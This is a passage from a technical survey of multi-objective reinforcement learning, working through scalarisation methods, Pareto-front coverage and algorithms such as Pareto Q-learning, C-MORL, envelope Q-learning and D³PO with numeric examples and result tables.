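The user can still train B and D separately and toss the coin. Li and colleagues note that with two objectives, joining neighbouring corners with straight lines produces the entire front. The corners must be neighbours, because B dominates an even mixture of A and D. With three or more objectives, it is harder to tell which corners to join. Li and colleagues' algorithm finds them by moving from corner to corner, so it needs one round of calculation per corner.

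The policies at neighbouring corners almost always differ in the action they take in just one state. A policy can therefore choose at random between the two actions in that state, instead of choosing a whole policy before each run, but the odds usually have to be unequal. Suppose the system spends 40% of its time in that state under one policy and 20% under the other. To land halfway between their average scores, the formula from Luo and Pappas requires choosing the first policy's action on two thirds of the visits. That action brings the system back to the state sooner, so it has to be chosen more often to fill the same amount of time. The resulting policy randomises in only one state, so being able to reach the whole front doesn't require much variety in behaviour.

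### When weighted sums do fail

A weighted sum with fixed weights cannot select a point inside an inward dent in the Pareto front. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that such a sum "provably fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts". Bhatnagar, Groth and Madani (2026) make the same claim in nearly the same words in *Pareto-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning via Smooth Tchebysheff Scalarization*. This limit matters only if the front has dents, and the front formed by the average rewards of stochastic policies in a finite process has none. This result covers language models, because they choose from a finite vocabulary and their responses have a maximum length.

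Lu and colleagues argue that a language model's random outputs make the relationship between its parameters and its scores non-convex. This can make training harder, but it doesn't make the set of achievable scores non-convex. The simple policy in the previous section, which picks outcomes using logits, also has a non-convex relationship between its parameters and its average scores, yet it can get arbitrarily close to any point in the polytope.

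If the policy must be deterministic, Qiu and colleagues show that a Pareto-optimal policy can score below some other policy under every weighting, as C does, so maximising a weighted sum never selects it. Designers may have good reasons to rule out randomness. For example, Grand-Clément mentions that it is hard to explain to health-care practitioners why a random number determined a treatment.

It is also real if one network can't represent the necessary mixtures. For example, a robot controller that outputs a single steering angle, plus a little noise, can learn to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but it can't choose between the two at random, and the angles in between lead to a collision. A designer can instead train two networks and choose one at random before each run, which restores the missing averages but requires storing both networks.

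The remaining case is a user who cares about the outcome of each run.

### Utility of the average, or average of the utility

As the earlier coin toss between A and D showed, it can matter whether a utility function u is applied to the average return or to each run. Researchers call u(E[R]), the utility of the average return, the scalarised expected return. They call E[u(R)], the average utility of single runs, the expected scalarised return. The two can lead to opposite choices unless u is a weighted sum.

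For the earlier user who insists on a minimum for the second objective, the utility is the first score if the second is at least 6, and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | Average scores | Utility of the average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | (8, 5) | 0 | 0 |
| Always C | (4, 6) | 4 | 4 |
| Always D | (0, 9) | 0 | 0 |
| B or D, half the time each | (4, 7) | 4 | 0 |
| B three quarters of the time, otherwise D | (6, 6) | 6 | 0 |

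Mixing B and D is best if only the averages count. But no single run of the mixture satisfies the user, since B falls short on the second objective and D scores zero on the first. If each run counts, C is the only useful behaviour of the three, although no weighted sum selects it.

The two criteria also need different algorithms. Kim, Suh and colleagues propose a common framework for both, and point out that the first criterion requires optimising the policy as a whole, while the second requires policies with a memory. For example, an agent that has already collected 6 on the second objective can turn to the first objective, but an agent in the same state that has collected only 5 can't. In *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2026) train several policies at once under the second criterion, each for a different utility function. Their algorithm learned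 better policies than earlier methods, with fewer interactions, on tasks from MO-Gymnasium, a standard collection of test environments.

Memory is not a problem when a language model gets its whole reward vector at the end of a response, because the trainer can compute u for each response and use it as an ordinary single reward. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) defines scalarisation for language models in this way. Training on the utility in the table would make C the highest-scoring answer, but it would also push the model to give C every time. Reaching an unsupported point therefore does not by itself prevent collapse.

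### Chebyshev scalarisation

Chebyshev scalarisation (also spelled Tchebycheff) judges a result by its worst weighted shortfall from an ideal point. The ideal point combines the best achievable score on each objective, here 10 from A and 9 from D, although no behaviour achieves both. For a result (x, y), the quantity to minimise is

max( w(10 − x), (1 − w)(9 − y) )

C falls short by 6 and 3, so its score is the larger of 6w and 3(1 − w). D's score is 10w, so C beats D when w is above 3/13. B's score is the larger of 2w and 4(1 − w), so C beats B when w is below 2/5. C therefore wins between 3/13 and 2/5, while D wins below that range, B wins from 2/5 to 9/11, and A wins above 9/11. On the drawing, results with equal scores form a right-angled corner instead of a straight line, and this corner can reach into the dent.

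These ranges assume deterministic policies. If policies may mix, the answer again depends on whether the rule is applied to the averages or to each run. At w = 1/4, C scores 2.25. The fair coin between B and D has averages of (4, 7), which score 1.5, better than C or any other achievable average. If the rule is applied to each run instead, B scores 3 and D scores 2.5, so the coin averages 2.75 and C is better. Chebyshev scalarisation of the averages therefore provides the control that Qiu and colleagues find missing from weighted sums, because w = 1/4 selects the even mixture and other weights select other mixtures.

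The rule depends on the ideal point, which a learning algorithm seldom knows in advance. An algorithm that had not yet found A might take (8, 9) as the ideal point, and would then choose C instead of B at w = 0.45. The rule also ignores improvements on any objective except the one with the worst weighted shortfall. At w = 0.35, a behaviour scoring (4, 5.8) would tie with C, although C dominates it. When a different objective becomes the worst, the direction of training changes abruptly. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu report in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* that fixed rules of this kind often make deep reinforcement learning unstable.

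### Smoothing the maximum

Smooth Chebyshev methods replace the maximum with

μ log( exp(w(10 − x)/μ) + exp((1 − w)(9 − y)/μ) )

Because the smoothing parameter μ is positive, every objective affects the score. With positive weights, a dominated result therefore always scores worse than the one that dominates it. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* introduced the method as a way for gradient-based algorithms to find all Pareto-optimal solutions with less computation, and Qiu and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning.

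Murillo-González and colleagues explain that the formula approaches the ordinary Chebyshev rule as μ falls towards zero and the weighted sum as μ grows. With deterministic policies, too much smoothing can therefore put trade-offs in dents out of reach again. In the example, C wins at w = 0.3 and μ = 1 with the lowest score, 2.65, against 2.91 for B and 3.05 for D. At μ = 3, D wins at that weight, and C does not win at any weight. Murillo-González and colleagues adjust the smoothing during training to balance stability against access to dents.

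Bhatnagar and colleagues apply the smooth rule to offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset instead of new trial and error. Their algorithm, STOMP, extends DPO to several objectives and rescales each reward according to its distribution in the data. They trained each of three protein-generating language models on each of three sets of laboratory measurements, and STOMP achieved the highest hypervolume in eight of the nine combinations. This result supports the algorithm as a whole, but it is weaker evidence for their explanation that weighted sums miss non-convex regions, because rescaling the rewards or spreading solutions more evenly along a convex front could also raise hypervolume.

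*GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for preference-conditioned policies, compares scalarisation rules more directly. On its highly non-convex fronts, smooth Chebyshev scalarisation gave the most robust hypervolume of the rules tested. The ideal point was also unknown in these experiments, so they used an estimate that changed during training.

### Concave utilities and lexicographic order

A utility function is concave if the utility of an average is never lower than the average of the utilities. One example is the lower of the two scores, which suits a user who wants no objective neglected. When this function is applied to average returns, mixing can increase utility. B alone has a utility of 5, but choosing B three quarters of the time and D otherwise gives average returns of (6, 6), and therefore a utility of 6.

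*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) turns this problem into a search for the w that makes the highest achievable weighted total as low as possible. In the example, the highest total is 9 − 9w up to w = 1/3 and 5 + 3w from there to 5/7, after which it keeps rising. Its lowest value is 6, at w = 1/3, which is also the best achievable utility. The highest total is a convex function of the weights, made of straight pieces, so an algorithm can find the minimum by moving downhill. But B and D tie at w = 1/3, so ordinary training with those weights could return either one, and the algorithm also has to find the right mixture of the two.

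Here only a random mix of policies achieves the best result, whereas with a weighted sum randomness is optional. The mix still needs little variety. Luo and Pappas prove that, if a utility of the averages rises whenever any objective improves, an optimal mix needs at most as many deterministic policies as there are objectives. With two objectives, two policies are enough, however many others lie on the front.

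Lexicographic order ranks the objectives and uses each lower one only to break ties on those above it. In the example, it selects A if the first objective has priority and D if the second does. In a finite process, a weighted sum can make the same selection if the weight on the top objective is large enough. A minimum requirement that applies to every run can select C, which no weighted sum can.

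### Weights that change during training

Lu and colleagues keep the weighted sum but adapt the rewards while a language model trains. Their hypervolume-guided method starts from weights that a person has chosen. After each training step, it tests the model on held-out problems and calculates how much the new result adds to the hypervolume of the best results so far. It then multiplies all rewards in the next step by

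0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(increase in hypervolume)

The factor is 0.5 if there is no improvement and approaches 2 if the improvement is large. It doesn't change the balance between the objectives. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also cancels any common factor, so the method should have almost no effect under GRPO unless Lu and colleagues left out that division.

Their gradient-based method does change the balance. For each objective, it calculates the gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that improves that objective. It multiplies the objective's weight by exp(ηI/μ), where I is the inner product of that gradient with the sum of all the gradients, η is the learning rate and μ here controls how fast the weights change. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The method favours objectives with large gradients that point the same way as the others. Suppose two objectives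 have gradients (3, 0) and (−1, 1). Their sum is (2, 1), so I is 6 for the first and −1 for the second, and the second loses weight. When objectives conflict, the method can therefore reduce the influence of the one with the smaller gradient.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They saved the model at intervals and averaged the scores of the versions that no other from the run dominated. The table compares the gradient-based method with the most accurate of three fixed weightings. REINFORCE and RLOO are simpler relatives of PPO.

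| Training algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Fixed | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| GRPO | Changing | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | Fixed | 0.764 | 1,375 | 0.830 |
| REINFORCE | Changing | 0.802 | 1,202 | 0.868 |
| RLOO | Fixed | 0.830 | 824 | 0.940 |
| RLOO | Changing | 0.820 | 701 | 0.980 |

Changing the weights mostly made answers shorter and clearer, though slightly less accurate under RLOO. But other training settings mattered as much. These runs used a falling learning rate and effectively switched off clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy. The hypervolume experiments used a constant learning rate, and in them REINFORCE with equal fixed weights reached an accuracy of 0.798, a length of 872 tokens and a clarity of 0.994. Its answers were much shorter and clearer than those of the gradient-based method under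 REINFORCE, and almost as accurate.

The hypervolume-guided method had mixed results. With GRPO and weights that favoured accuracy, it improved all three measures. With RLOO and the same weights, accuracy rose only from 0.827 to 0.829, while responses grew from 677 to 813 tokens and clarity fell from 0.965 to 0.940.

All of these results could occur on a front without dents. If the weights settle and training then finds the best policy for them, that policy is optimal for a fixed weighted sum and therefore supported. Changing the weights during training can still help by directing effort to objectives that are slow to learn, or by leading the model away from a poor solution. Lu and colleagues found that conciseness improved quickly and then needed little weight, while the weight on accuracy kept growing. Two other models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, did have a real trade-off,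 since their shorter responses were consistently less accurate, and both methods gave only limited gains on them.

Lu and Jiang later compared nine ways of combining objectives, including fixed weights, smooth Chebyshev scalarisation and changing weights. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy fell from its peak under nearly every method as conciseness and clarity improved. With the same procedure on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, accuracy fell only under fixed weights, although one other method failed to learn at all. Nonlinear scalarisations and changing weights can therefore help, but they didn't reliably prevent the loss of accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base.

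They explain that a small training step improves an objective if, among the answers the model currently produces, higher combined scores tend to go with higher scores on that objective. Suppose a model gives B half the time and D half the time, and the weights are equal. B has the higher combined score, 6.5 against 4.5, but the lower second score, 5 against 9, so training favours B and lowers the second objective. The relationship can reverse as the model's answers change, so an objective may improve at first and decline later.

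Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when this relationship becomes too weak. On MATH-500, final accuracy was 0.435 with COVER and 0.358 with fixed weights, though COVER's accuracy still ended 0.101 below its peak.

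## How are sets of different Pareto-optimal policies learned?

Training on one weighted sum produces one policy. To offer A, B and D, a designer must train at least three times, each time with weights from a different range. These ranges are unknown before training, so outer-loop methods use the results so far to choose the weights for the next run. Inner-loop methods keep track of many trade-offs within a single run. Population methods train a group of policies side by side, then direct further training at gaps in the front.

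### Choosing the next weights

*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) describes optimistic linear support, an outer-loop method that keeps a list of weights to try. The list starts with only the extremes, which each put all the weight on one objective. The algorithm trains a policy for one entry and records the policy's whole return vector. It then calculates the corner weights, where the best policy found so far changes from one to another. It adds these to the list, ranks them by how much a new policy could improve the weighted total there, and trains the next policy for the top-ranked one. It stops when the list is empty.

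On the five behaviours, this takes five runs.

| Run | w | Best total so far | Highest total still possible | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | A, with 10 |
| 2 | 0 | – | – | D, with 9 |
| 3 | 9/19 (0.47) | 4.74 | 9.47 | B, with 6.42 |
| 4 | 1/3 (0.33) | 6.00 | 7.19 | B or D, with 6.00 |
| 5 | 5/7 (0.71) | 7.14 | 8.06 | A or B, with 7.14 |

After two runs, the set contains A and D, whose totals are equal at w = 9/19. These runs found the maximum score on each objective, 10 on the first and 9 on the second, so no policy's total at w = 9/19 can exceed that of a hypothetical policy scoring (10, 9).

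Training at w = 9/19 finds B, which creates corner weights at 1/3 and 5/7. It also shows that no policy can have a total above 6.42 at w = 9/19. Given this and the earlier limits, the best possible result at w = 1/3 would be (3.56, 9), a gain of 1.19 over the current best. At w = 5/7 it would be (10, 3.2), a gain of 0.91, so the algorithm trains at 1/3 first and then at 5/7. Neither run improves the total, so the algorithm stops with A, B and D.

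Checking only the corner weights is enough. Between two neighbouring corner weights, the best total in the current set is a straight line in w. The best achievable total is the maximum of several straight lines, so it can only bend upwards, and the gap between the two totals is largest at one of the corner weights. If no corner weight offers an improvement, no other weight does either, and the set is a complete convex coverage set. A designer who tried w = 0, 0.5 and 1 would have found the same three policies in three runs, but wouldn't have known that the set was complete. C never appears because it isn't the best policy under any weighted sum.

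### When training is imperfect

The guarantee assumes that every run finds the best policy for its weights. In *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mossalam, Assael and colleagues (2016) combined the method with neural networks, which are not guaranteed to find that policy. Their version still calculates the highest possible total as if all earlier results were optimal, but uses it only as a rough guide.

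A single poor run can distort this calculation. Suppose run 3 had returned C, with a total of 5.05, instead of B. The corner weights would then be 3/7 and 1/2. The algorithm would calculate possible gains of at most 0.29 and 0.30 there, but B would actually improve the totals by 1.14 and 1.5. If the algorithm ignored calculated gains below 0.5, it would stop with A, C and D and never find B.

Mossalam and colleagues also start each run from the network trained for the nearest earlier weights. They tested this on deep sea treasure, a small grid in which a submarine chooses between ten treasures, with the more valuable ones further away. Copying all of the network except its last layer worked better than copying everything or starting from scratch. They changed the treasure values so that every treasure was a supported point, so the front in this test had no dents. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement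 Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses the deep version because it can train with existing single-reward algorithms.

Alegre and colleagues get more behaviours from fewer training runs by combining stored policies. For each available action, the system predicts the return vector of taking that action and then following each stored policy. It weights the objectives in each vector by the user's preferences and takes the action with the highest total. If the predictions are accurate, the resulting policy is at least as good for those weights as the best stored policy, and it can behave in a way that none of the stored policies does. On deep sea treasure, three trained policies were enough to produce the whole convex coverage set.

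On a simulated robot arm with four targets, their algorithm needed five policies. Neither choosing weights at random nor training for the weights on which the current set does worst matched its performance with three times as many. Yet the second method had a higher hypervolume than their algorithm for the first six policies, so a set can be widely spread and still serve the average user less well.

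### Carrying sets of vectors through learning

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps a table of expected returns, one for each action in each state. It estimates an action's return as the immediate reward plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. With several objectives, there may be no single best estimate. Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, therefore store a set of vectors for each action. In their algorithm, Pareto Q-learning, the set for action a in state s is

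Q(s, a) = R(s, a) ⊕ γ ND(s, a)

R is the average immediate reward vector. ND is the set of non-dominated vectors available from the next state. The symbol ⊕ means adding R to every vector in the set.

Suppose the five behaviours are routes through two rooms, and γ is 1. Going left earns (2, 1) and leads to a room with three exits worth (6, 4), (2, 5) and (1, 3). Going right earns nothing and leads to a room with two exits worth (10, 0) and (0, 9). In the left room, (6, 4) dominates (1, 3), so the algorithm drops (1, 3), which would have led to E. Adding (2, 1) to the other two gives (8, 5) and (4, 6), which are B and C. The right room gives A and D. None of these four dominates another, so the algorithm keeps them all in the starting state's set.

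Pareto Q-learning thus finds C, which optimistic linear support cannot. An older inner-loop method, convex hull value iteration, keeps only vectors that maximise some weighted sum of the objectives. It would keep (2, 5) in the left room, because that exit is best there when w is below 1/5. But it would drop C at the start, because D is better than C at those weights.

To follow C, the system chooses the action whose set contains (4, 6), which is going left. It then subtracts the reward of (2, 1) and looks for (2, 5) in the next room. This step is one reason to store R and ND separately. Another is that vectors enter and leave the sets during learning as estimates change. If the table held only the sums, the algorithm could not match each old vector with the new one that should update it.

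The system also needs a rule for choosing actions while it learns. One option Van Moffaert and Nowé propose is to prefer the action whose set has the largest hypervolume. Measured from the reference point (−1, −1), the left room's set has a hypervolume of 59 and the right room's has 20, so the system would visit A and D only when it explored at random. Another option is to count the non-dominated vectors each action offers, and here the two rooms tie.

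In tests with two and three objectives, Pareto Q-learning reached a higher hypervolume than earlier algorithms. But the sets of vectors it stores can grow quickly. If an action can lead to either of two states with ten vectors each, the algorithm has to combine each vector from one state with each from the other, producing 100 vectors before pruning. The method also needs a table entry for every state and action, so it suits small problems but not robots with continuous movements. Van Moffaert and Nowé argue, but do not prove, that the estimates converge.

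If the environment is fully known, the corner-to-corner algorithm by Li and colleagues avoids repeated training and growing sets. It solves one weighted problem to find a policy at a corner of the front. It then evaluates every deterministic policy that differs from this one in a single state, discards the dominated ones, and uses the rest to work out which edges and faces of the front meet at that corner. With five states and five actions, each corner has only 20 of these neighbouring policies to check.

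### Training a population

For continuous control, researchers mostly train many neural networks and choose which to train further. Prediction-guided MORL (PG-MORL), introduced by Jie Xu and colleagues in 2020, starts with several policies trained on evenly spaced weightings of the objectives, then proceeds in generations like an evolutionary algorithm. A model fitted to past training data estimates how each policy's returns on the objectives would change with further training under different weights. The algorithm selects the combination of policies and weights predicted to improve the Pareto front most, trains those policies under the chosen weights, and keeps the resulting policies that no other policy dominates.

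In *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) object that PG-MORL depends heavily on the accuracy of its predictions and that the time it needs to pick the best combination grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Their method, C-MORL (constrained MORL), replaces the predictions with a simple measure of how isolated each policy is.

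C-MORL first trains a few policies with PPO on evenly spaced weights and saves intermediate versions during training. It then selects policies by crowding distance, a measure from evolutionary optimisation. A policy's crowding distance is the gap between its two neighbours on each objective, divided by that objective's full range and summed over all objectives. In the set A, B, C and D, B scores 6/10 + 6/9, or 1.27, and C scores 8/10 + 4/9, or 1.24. The algorithm always selects the extreme policies, here A and D, and fills the remaining places with the policies that have the largest crowding distances.

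It then pushes each selected policy towards each objective in turn. To push a policy towards objective l, a training step solves

maximise G_l, subject to G_i ≥ βG_i′ for every other objective i

where G is the policy's expected return, G′ is its value before the step, and β is usually 0.9. In practice, the algorithm adds log(G_i − βG_i′)/t to the training objective for each constraint, where t is a constant. This term falls steeply as a return approaches its limit, which discourages the policy from crossing it. After a number of steps, the algorithm selects again from all the policies found so far. A user who later supplies weights gets the stored policy with the highest total.

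If C-MORL starts from B and tries to improve the second objective, the first is allowed to fall from 8 to 7.2, then to 6.48 and so on, so the policy can move along the front towards D. Requiring at least 4 on the first objective would select C or, if policies can be mixed, an even mixture of B and D, which averages (4, 7).

The rule works as intended only when returns are positive. If the return for energy use is −10, 0.9 times that value is −9, so the constraint would require an improvement instead of allowing a small loss. Liu and colleagues prove that a stricter choice of limits guarantees Pareto-optimal results, but they don't use it because it would exclude some useful policies and require comparing all policies at every step.

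### How a set of policies can still be narrow

Separate networks resist collapse because they don't share parameters. An update that makes one network better at A leaves the network that does D unchanged, and the algorithm keeps that network until it finds a policy that dominates it. Frequent answers can crowd out rare ones within a single policy, but this cannot remove a policy from the set. However, nothing ensures that the networks learn different behaviours in the first place.

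Different weights often lead to the same behaviour. C-MORL's usual starting weights for two objectives are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. On the five behaviours, these would produce D, D, B, B, A and A. With real robots, two runs that learn the same behaviour will differ slightly by chance, for example with scores of (8, 5) and (8.1, 4.9). Neither dominates the other, so both stay in the set, and the number of policies overstates the number of useful choices.

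*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) uses two measures of this problem. The paper studies single networks that take weights as an input, but the same calculations apply to separate policies. Effective coverage is exp(−Σ ρₖ ln ρₖ), where ρₖ is the share of all weights for which policy k is best. It is 1 if one policy is best for all weights and 3 if three policies are each best for a third of them. For A, B and D it is 2.98. Adding the near-duplicate (8.1, 4.9) raises it to 3.87, because B and its near-duplicate are each best for part of the range where B alone was best before. A high score can therefore also come from policies that hardly differ.

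A more informative measure is abandoned preference mass, the share of weights for which a set achieves less than 90% of the best total in a reference set. If training produced only B, B's total would be less than 90% of the best total among A, B and D whenever w is below 0.28 or above 0.83, so the abandoned preference mass would be 45%.

Much of this loss does not show up in averages. Expected utility, a common benchmark measure, finds the highest weighted total in the set for each of many weights, then averages these totals. B alone scores 6.5, which is 87% of the 7.45 scored by the set of A, B and D. Its share of the full front's hypervolume was similar, at 84%.

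A set can also have gaps, such as the one a failed run left at B in the example above. C-MORL moves outwards from existing policies in small steps, so it may miss a behaviour that training can reach only by passing through much worse ones.

### Coverage of continuous-control fronts

Liu and colleagues tested C-MORL on simulated robots from MO-Gymnasium and on a building's heating system. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the objectives to trade off are forward speed and jumping height, and a three-objective version adds energy use. For the four-legged Ant, they are speed in two different directions, again with energy use as an optional third. For Humanoid, they are speed and energy use. The building task balances comfort, energy cost and sudden changes in power use, and a nine-objective version scores each of the three floors separately.

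The table gives average hypervolumes, and the third column shows the best result from any other tested method. It also gives the sparsity of PG-MORL and C-MORL. Lower sparsity means closer spacing.

| Task and number of objectives | PG-MORL | Best other method | C-MORL | Sparsity, PG-MORL | Sparsity, C-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 2 (×10⁵) | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.39 | 513 | 33 |
| Hopper, 3 (×10⁷) | 1.59 | 1.94 | 2.29 | 76 | 28 |
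| Ant, 2 (×10⁵) | 0.35 | 3.10 | 3.13 | 2,200 | 1,670 |
| Ant, 3 (×10⁷) | 0.94 | 3.82 | 4.09 | 20 | 30 |
| Humanoid, 2 (×10⁵) | 2.62 | 3.30 | 3.43 | 1,300 | 1,800 |
| Building, 3 (×10¹²) | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| Building, 9 (×10³¹) | Over 100 hours | 7.28 | 7.93 | – | 2,790 |

C-MORL has the highest hypervolume on every task, but some of its leads are small. Liu and colleagues report gains of up to 35%, yet the largest gain over the next-best method is 18%, on Hopper with three objectives. On Ant with two objectives, the lead is 1%, far less than the variation between runs. C-MORL also has the highest hypervolume on three tasks with discrete actions and up to six objectives, though on one of them, Minecart, another method has higher expected utility.

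With two objectives, the square root of the sparsity is a typical distance between neighbouring results. For C-MORL on Hopper, this distance is about 6 and the expected utility is 256, so the front is dense. On Ant, the distance is about 41 and the expected utility is 429, so the front has noticeable gaps.

On Humanoid, the sparsity of MORL/D, another population method, rounded to zero, but its hypervolume was 18% lower than C-MORL's and its expected utility was 10% lower. A user with unusual preferences could lose far more than these averages indicate.

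C-MORL's use of crowding distance to choose policies may matter less than its design implies. On Ant with three objectives, crowding distance gave a hypervolume of 4.10 and random choice gave 3.91, with three runs each. The random runs had a standard deviation of 0.31, so the difference could be due to chance.

C-MORL scored much lower in a later comparison. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested it against their own method, D³PO, which trains one network for all weightings of the objectives.

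| Task and number of objectives | C-MORL, original score | C-MORL, later score | D³PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 2 (×10⁵) | 1.39 | 1.18 | 1.35 |
| Hopper, 3 (×10⁷) | 2.29 | 1.62 | 2.20 |
| Ant, 2 (×10⁵) | 3.13 | 0.59 | 2.88 |
| Ant, 3 (×10⁷) | 4.09 | 0.99 | 3.65 |
| Humanoid, 2 (×10⁵) | 3.43 | 2.08 | 4.03 |
| Building, 9 (×10³¹) | 7.93 | 6.38 | 7.77 |

Ambadkar and colleagues explain that they used newer versions of the simulated robots and gave every method the same amount of experience. They say the original C-MORL scores came from six to eight times as much experience as the C-MORL paper stated, because the paper did not count parallel training processes.

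Several of the scores that Ambadkar and colleagues report for other methods match those of Liu and colleagues to the last digit, including the error margins. On Hopper and Humanoid, their scores for a method called PreCo are identical to those that Liu and colleagues reported for GPI-LS, a different algorithm. This is hard to explain if Ambadkar and colleagues retrained every method on the newer robots. Their C-MORL scores are new, so they are still evidence that C-MORL's coverage depends strongly on the simulator version and the amount of training.

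Nobody knows the true front for these robots, so hypervolume can be used to compare methods but not to measure how much of the front is missing. When Liu and colleagues doubled C-MORL's training on Hopper with two objectives, its hypervolume rose from 1.39 to 1.45, so the shorter runs had probably missed at least 4% of the achievable hypervolume. Judging by D³PO's score on Humanoid, C-MORL's original hypervolume there was about 15% short, if results from the two simulator versions are comparable.

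## Can one network hold the whole front?

C-MORL stores a separate network for each trade-off, whereas D³PO achieves hypervolumes of the same order with one preference-conditioned policy. Before each run, the training algorithm draws random weights, feeds them to the network along with the state, and uses the same weights to score its actions. At w = 0.2, D earns a total of 7.2 and A only 2, so training makes D more likely when the input is 0.2. At w = 0.8, it makes A more likely. A user can later supply any weights, including ones not drawn in training.

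The network can ignore this input. On the five behaviours, always producing B gives 87% of the best achievable expected utility. The behaviours also share parameters, so an update that improves A at w = 0.8 can damage D at w = 0.2. But even a perfect network would produce B for every w between 1/3 and 5/7, so a lack of response to changes in w isn't always a fault.

### Sharing discoveries between weightings

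Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, extended Q-learning to a single conditioned network. For each action a in state s, the network predicts a vector Q(s, a, **w**), the expected return on every objective if the system takes that action and then acts according to the weights **w**. Suppose the action earns the reward vector r and leads to state s′. The simplest update, which they call scalarised, moves the prediction towards

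r + γQ(s′, a*, **w**), where a* maximises **w** · Q(s′, a′, **w**) over actions a′

The dot stands for the weighted total. Their method, envelope Q-learning, also searches over other weights **w**′:

r + γQ(s′, a*, **w***), where a* and **w*** maximise **w** · Q(s′, a′, **w**′) over actions a′ and weights **w**′

The envelope update takes extra candidates for what to do next from other weights, but it still scores every candidate with the original weights. Suppose a half-trained network has found both B and D but attached them to the wrong weights, so that it heads for B at w = 0.2 and for D at w = 0.5. At w = 0.2, the scalarised update uses B's vector, worth 5.6. It can't use D's, worth 7.2, because the network has stored it under w = 0.5. The envelope update finds D immediately. It also transfers B to w = 0.5, where B is worth 6.5 and D only 4.5.

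The maximum therefore allows what is learned under one set of weights to be used under others, which speeds up learning. It doesn't directly reward variety. It can also spread mistakes, since an overestimate under one set of weights can become the target for others.

In practice, the algorithm searches a random batch of weights instead of all of them. It also trains on each stored step under many different weights, which works because the reward vector and the next state don't depend on the weights. Yang and colleagues prove that exact updates converge to the best achievable weighted total for every weighting. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, which are hard to fit to the vectors because the best vector can jump when the weights change slightly. The training loss therefore shifts gradually from errors in the vectors to errors in the weighted totals.

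One test of envelope Q-learning used a tree with six levels of branches and 64 fruits at the ends. Each fruit has a value for each of six nutrients and is the best choice under some weighting of them. Envelope Q-learning had a coverage ratio of 0.987, compared with 0.914 for the scalarised version. This ratio combines the share of the agent's results that are optimal with the share of optimal results that it found. Both versions did worse with 128 fruits. On a version of Super Mario Bros. with five objectives, average utility was 321 with the envelope update and 163 without it, but results varied so much over five runs that this gap is only about twice its standard error.

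### When objectives pull in opposite directions

Ambadkar and colleagues attribute part of the collapse in conditioned networks to objectives cancelling each other out. Most PPO-based methods combine the objectives' advantages into one weighted number before updating the policy. If an action has an advantage of +4 on one objective and −4 on the other, equal weights give zero, and the policy learns nothing from it. In their robot experiments, the gradients of two objectives pointed in opposing directions in 36% to 53% of training steps. Adding the advantages first removed up to 65% of their combined size.

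D³PO predicts the return on each objective separately, calculates separate advantages, and applies PPO's clipping to each before weighting them. Clipping depends on ρ, an action's new probability divided by its old one. Once ρ exceeds 1 + ε, a positive advantage stops pushing the probability up. Suppose ε is 0.2, the weights are equal, and an action has advantages of +6 and −2. The usual method combines these into +2 (half of 6 minus half of 2) and raises the action's probability until ρ reaches 1.2. D³PO starts with the same push, but beyond 1.2 only the −2 still counts, so the next step lowers the probability.

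The two methods therefore differ only when clipping takes effect, as Ambadkar and colleagues show. With advantages of +4 and −4, D³PO initially makes no change either, which is right at equal weights because the action doesn't improve the weighted total. The 65% figure measures disagreement between objectives, and much of the cancelled signal wouldn't help with the weights in question.

### A penalty for behaving alike

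D³PO also compares the policy's actions under the current weights **w** with its actions under slightly different weights **w**′. It adds a penalty proportional to

(KL(π(·|s, **w**) ‖ π(·|s, **w**′)) − α‖**w** − **w**′‖₁)²

The last term is the L1 distance between the two sets of weights, multiplied by a constant α. For weights of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.55, 0.45), the distance is 0.1, so with α = 1 the penalty is zero when the KL divergence is also 0.1. If the policy draws a single number from a normal distribution of fixed width, its average action must shift by 0.45 standard deviations to produce a KL divergence of 0.1.

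The size of that shift depends on how random the policy is. A nearly deterministic policy can satisfy the penalty with a tiny change in its actions, and different actions need not lead to a different trade-off. The penalty also pushes the network to change where it shouldn't, such as in the range where B is always best. Such ranges are probably narrow in robot tasks with densely packed fronts.

Ambadkar and colleagues removed each component in turn and trained for 1.5 million steps, fewer than in their main comparison. The table gives hypervolumes, in units of 10⁵, on the two-objective versions.

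| Task | Full D³PO | Weighting before clipping | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1.30 | 1.23 | 1.22 |
| Ant | 1.91 | 1.53 | 1.86 |
| Humanoid | 3.76 | 1.50 | 2.32 |

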